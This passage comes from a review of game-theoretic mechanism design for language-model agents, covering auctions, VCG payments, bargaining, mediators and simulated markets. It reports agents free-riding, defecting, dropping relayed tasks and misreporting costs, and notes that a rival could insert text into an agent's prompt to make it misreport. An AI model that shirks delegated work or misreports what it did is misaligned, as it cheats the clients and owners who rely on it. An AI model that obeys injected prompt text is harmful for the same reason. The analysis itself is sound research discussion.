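Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee held for one model and barely at all for the other, smaller one. But they define a violation as a false report that changes the outcome in the agent's favour, and the smaller model's bids probably didn't do that. If the runner-up bid its true value of 65, any bid from 75 to 100 would have won at a price of 65, for the same profit of 25. The errors would have mattered against other rivals. If a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction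 and missed a profit of 10. If a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5. The smaller model failed to find the dominant strategy, but that isn't evidence that it tried to manipulate the auction.

The bargaining task has no dominant strategy, so it tests only whether agents find good deals. Two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each, and each agent values a different good twice as much as the other good. Their total value is 400 if each takes all of its preferred good, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly. When the agents talked freely, their agreements averaged about 75% of the maximum, the same as an even split. Fixed message formats raised this to 84% for Llama 4 Scout but only to 76% for the smaller model. Adding a program that rejected invalid messages mostly made the results more consistent.

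In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. This result provides little evidence about incentives because, as Albayaydh and Zhao report, their program gave the agents the same strict instructions in conditions that were meant to differ, and they ran out of model access before finishing.

More capable models do better when the problem is mainly arithmetic. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, July 2026) tested 25 commercial models that bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The only rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half the client's value, capped at 300. Seventeen models bid this amount for all 25 values they were given. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often bid too high or too low.

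Older models made more mistakes. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimates that GPT-4 missed the best strategy in about 14% of games that required looking no more than two steps ahead, and Claude 3 Opus in about 11%. Neither model was recent when the thesis appeared in May 2026.

A designer can allow for such mistakes by making the right choice clearly better. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, model agents with a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. In a common version, a relay that gains g by forwarding does so with probability

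1/(1 + e^(−g/s)),

where s measures how error-prone it is. If s = 2, a relay that gains 6 by forwarding does so 95% of the time, but one that gains 0.5 does so only 56% of the time. The smallest fee that makes forwarding dominant leaves g at zero in the worst case, and this relay would then forward only half the time.

### Does a changeable prompt break VCG payments?

VCG payments are meant to make stating one's true costs or values a dominant strategy. Guo argues that they fail for language-model agents because the same model can prefer option a under one prompt and option b under another. According to the theorem in Guo's thesis, for any payment rule there is some set of prompts under which telling the truth isn't dominant for at least one agent. In the proof, an agent gains by reporting the preferences it would have had under a different prompt.

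The proof has a sign error, as a small example shows. Suppose that under its actual prompt, agent 1 values a at 6 and b at 4. The other agents together value a at 10 and b at 5. If everyone is truthful, VCG chooses a, because a totals 16 and b totals 9. Agent 1 can make VCG choose b by claiming to value b at 15 and a at 0. VCG then charges it 5, which is what the others lose by getting b instead of a.

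| Agent 1's report | Option chosen | Agent 1's utility under VCG | Agent 1's utility with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | a | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| False | b | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The proof reverses the sign of the charge, so the agent receives 5 for harming the others. With the usual sign, the lie isn't profitable. No other choice of prompts would make lying profitable either, because under VCG an agent's utility is everybody's total value minus an amount that the agent can't influence, and a truthful report already leads the mechanism to choose the option with the highest total.

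The argument casts fair doubt on the assumption that an agent has a fixed valuation, but it doesn't refute VCG, because VCG's guarantee applies separately to each valuation an agent might have. If relay A's cost is 1 under one prompt and 6 under another, A should claim 1 under the first and 6 under the second.

VCG doesn't protect an agent against changes to its prompt. Suppose A claims a cost of 1 and wins the job at a price of 4, but a new instruction then raises its cost to 6. A would lose 2 by doing the job, although its claim was true when it made it. A rival that could insert text into A's prompt before the claim could also make A claim 6 and lose a job it should have won.

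Guo estimates that prompts rarely reverse an agent's preferences, between 1.5% and 3.1% of the time for the four models in the thesis. These estimates assume that nobody chooses the prompts maliciously.

Guo recommends *obviously strategy-proof* mechanisms, in which the worst result of acting honestly is at least as good as the best result of deviating. For example, a client could lower its price step by step while each relay decides whether to stay in. While the price is above a relay's cost, quitting earns the relay 0, and staying earns it at least 0 if it drops out before the price falls below its cost, so it doesn't need to think about the others' claims. Such a mechanism helps an agent that reasons poorly, but not one whose instructions change after it has won.

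The cost an agent reports is its owner's. A's owner pays the same electricity bill whatever prompt the agent is given. If the agent claims 6 for a job that costs its owner 1, it has misreported the owner's valuation without changing it.

### Should an owner be honest with its own agent?

Dube studies owners who describe what they want to an agent, which then acts for them. Dube proves that the most an owner can gain by lying to the agent equals the owner's payoff from the best action that any instruction could produce, minus the payoff from the action the agent takes when the owner is honest. Honest instructions are therefore optimal if and only if they already lead the agent to take that best action.

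Suppose A's owner has a cost of 3 and would receive a VCG payment of 4, but its agent doubles any cost it is given before bidding. If the owner reports 3, the agent claims 6 and loses the job. If the owner reports 1.5, the agent claims 3, wins, and earns the owner a profit of 1. Claiming the true cost is a dominant strategy in the auction, but the owner must understate its cost to the agent for the agent to claim the true one.

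An agent that claimed 6 whatever its owner said would give the owner no reason to lie, because no instruction would change the claim. The agent would also be useless, so honest instructions can be optimal even when the agent performs badly.

Restrictions on an agent can create the same incentive to lie. In the test with 25 models, Dube added a cap that let through only 40% of any part of a bid above 40. For a client with a value of 200, a model's best bid was 100, but the cap reduced that bid to 64, which lowered the client's expected profit from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client claimed a value of 380, the model would bid 190, the cap would reduce that to 100, and the client would recover the lost profit. With every model, clients could gain by exaggerating their value. For the 17 models that bid optimally, the gain averaged 5.79 across five client values.

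A strict limit of 64 would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because no instruction could produce a higher bid, but the client would be left with 29.0. Dube proves that this trade-off holds whenever there is a single best action. If a restriction prevents an honestly instructed agent from taking that action, either the owner can gain by lying or no instruction can make the agent take it.

Dube added the cap without telling the models. The test therefore shows how such a cap affects a client's incentives, but not that safety training works like a cap or that real clients exaggerate.

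The theorem distinguishes a relay's owner from the model that does the relaying, though the word "agent" tends to cover both. A protocol can make forwarding dominant for the owner, but the model may still skip the work. The owner then loses money and has a reason to change the instructions or the model. If dropping tasks pays better but the model habitually forwards them, the owner has the same reason to make it stop. Incentives may therefore affect the model mostly through its owner, and only once the owner notices the loss.

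### Mediators for owners and for agents

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the incentives owners face when choosing an agent. They use *mediator* to mean a party, such as a platform, that changes the rules, payments or information so that owners' choices produce better results. In one example, each of two owners does best with a cheap model whatever the other chooses, but both would earn more if they used better models and one gave up a tool that helps it bargain.

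They also show how a promise can make a choice dominant without costing anything. In their example, two owners must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents.

| | Owner 2 chooses language | Owner 2 chooses structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 chooses language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Owner 1 chooses structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Each owner wants to match the other, so neither has a dominant strategy. The mediator promises 8 to an owner that chooses language when the other doesn't. With that promise, choosing language alone brings 6, which is more than an owner gets when both choose the structured format. Choosing language is therefore dominant for both, and if both choose it, the mediator pays nothing.

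The same promise would work in the two-relay chain if the client could keep it. The client could offer to pay A 5 whenever A forwards a task that B drops. Forwarding would then earn A 1 instead of −4 in that case, so it would be A's dominant strategy, and the client would pay nothing extra as long as B forwarded. But the client would need to know that A had forwarded the task, and it is far harder for a client to see what a relay did than for a platform to see which format an owner chose.

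Madmon and Tennenholtz then use data from earlier bargaining experiments to calculate what mediation could achieve. Two owners each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the average results for the pair they chose. Without mediation, the only equilibrium is Claude 3.5 Sonnet paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. If the platform allowed only Gemini models, except for one outdated version, the total would rise by 11.26%. If it recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to owners who followed the recommendations, the total would rise by 29.6%, and the vouchers would cost about a third of the gain.

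These figures are predictions about rational owners, since no owner chose a model and no mediator ran. They are also calculated as if the measured averages were exact, but a small error in one average could change which pair is the equilibrium.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a mediator in a simulated market with 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit reduced its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. It therefore had to trade, but it could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told every agent to maximise its own utility and that it had no obligation to cooperate.

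Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds. They added 16 agents programmed to cheat, in stages after rounds 50, 100 and 150. The table gives the average honest agent's total utility under five of the eight.

| Rules | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners | 1,352 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 | 1,130 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

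If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Sealed hardware would likewise prevent cheating in a relay, without needing a reward to outweigh the temptation.

The market with only communication didn't collapse, although Ng and Shen say in their introduction that self-interested agents tend towards defection if nothing restrains them. Honest agents' utility was 318 in the first 50 rounds and still 283 in the last 50, when nearly half the agents were cheats. Repeated dealings can explain this even if the agents had no goodwill. They remembered how their partners had behaved, and the instructions printed in the paper gave the number of the current round but not of the last one, so the agents couldn't reason backwards from the end.

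The contract results are harder to interpret. Agents broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, even though delivering a single unit, worth about 3 in trade, was better than taking the penalty of 6. But some contracts may have covered more units, and the agents programmed to cheat may account for some of the breaches.

Ng and Shen also tried to break the mediated market by giving the cheats language-model instructions for sabotage. The most damaging of six versions reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, while the first version increased it by 14%. Each version was run only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the small gap between contracts and communication alone, but it is less likely to explain the large gap between the mediator and paid punishment.

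### When agents comply too much or too little

Some agents comply even when it is against their self-interest. In Malenfant's game, Fable 5 nearly always helped the next agent, even to its own detriment, while GPT-5.6 Sol generally helped only when it benefited from doing so. Both are recent models, so greater ability doesn't by itself make agents more selfish.

Earlier studies that Ng and Shen summarise found more selfish conduct. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play public goods games, in which each player gains by letting the others contribute. Conventional models kept contributing at rates of 69–94%, while reasoning models contributed at rates of only 27–63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free riding. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested defected in social dilemmas when no mechanism supported cooperation.

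Training models to be helpful plausibly causes excessive compliance, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. Whatever the cause, a client can't safely design a protocol that depends on it. Suppose 90% of relays forward tasks even though dropping them would pay better. A chain of three relays then delivers 73% of the time. If half of those relays' owners notice and switch to a model that drops tasks, only 45% of relays still forward, and the chain delivers 9% of the time. The client might not see the switch coming, because, as Albayaydh and Zhao point out, an owner can change an agent's strategic behaviour by replacing its model, without any sign of this in the protocol.

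An agent that deviates when compliance is its dominant strategy is less of a threat to the theory, because its owner bears the loss and has a reason to correct the mistake. Until then, the client has to treat the agent as faulty. Raising the fee won't help if the agent misunderstands the rules, but simpler rules might.

### What changes when there is money at stake

In these experiments, the payoff was a number that the researchers either gave the models in their instructions or calculated afterwards, and the models kept nothing. Ng and Shen instructed their agents to be selfish, so the results show how DeepSeek-V3 plays a selfish trader, not how a company's purchasing agent would behave without that instruction.

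An owner with money at stake would also respond over time. They could test hundreds of prompts, keep the most profitable, and look for flaws in the client's checks. If skimping saves 3 per job, an engineer's afternoon spent on this is worthwhile over a million jobs, though not for one. Simulations with fixed models and instructions leave out this trial and error, so they may make a protocol look safer than it is. They may also overstate the problem of careless agents, because an owner who lost real money would replace them.

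Simulated agents are usually told the payoffs. A real relay has to estimate its costs, the chance of detection and the chance that the client will collect the penalty. An agent that responds perfectly to a stated penalty of 50 might ignore one it has never seen anyone pay.

Larger simulations can make the setting more realistic. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell for invented users over 30 simulated days. The platform records who owns each item, its condition and what the agents promised, so researchers can trace a failure to a particular transaction. But to learn how incentives affect owners, an experiment would have to let real owners write the instructions, change models between rounds, and keep what their agents earned.
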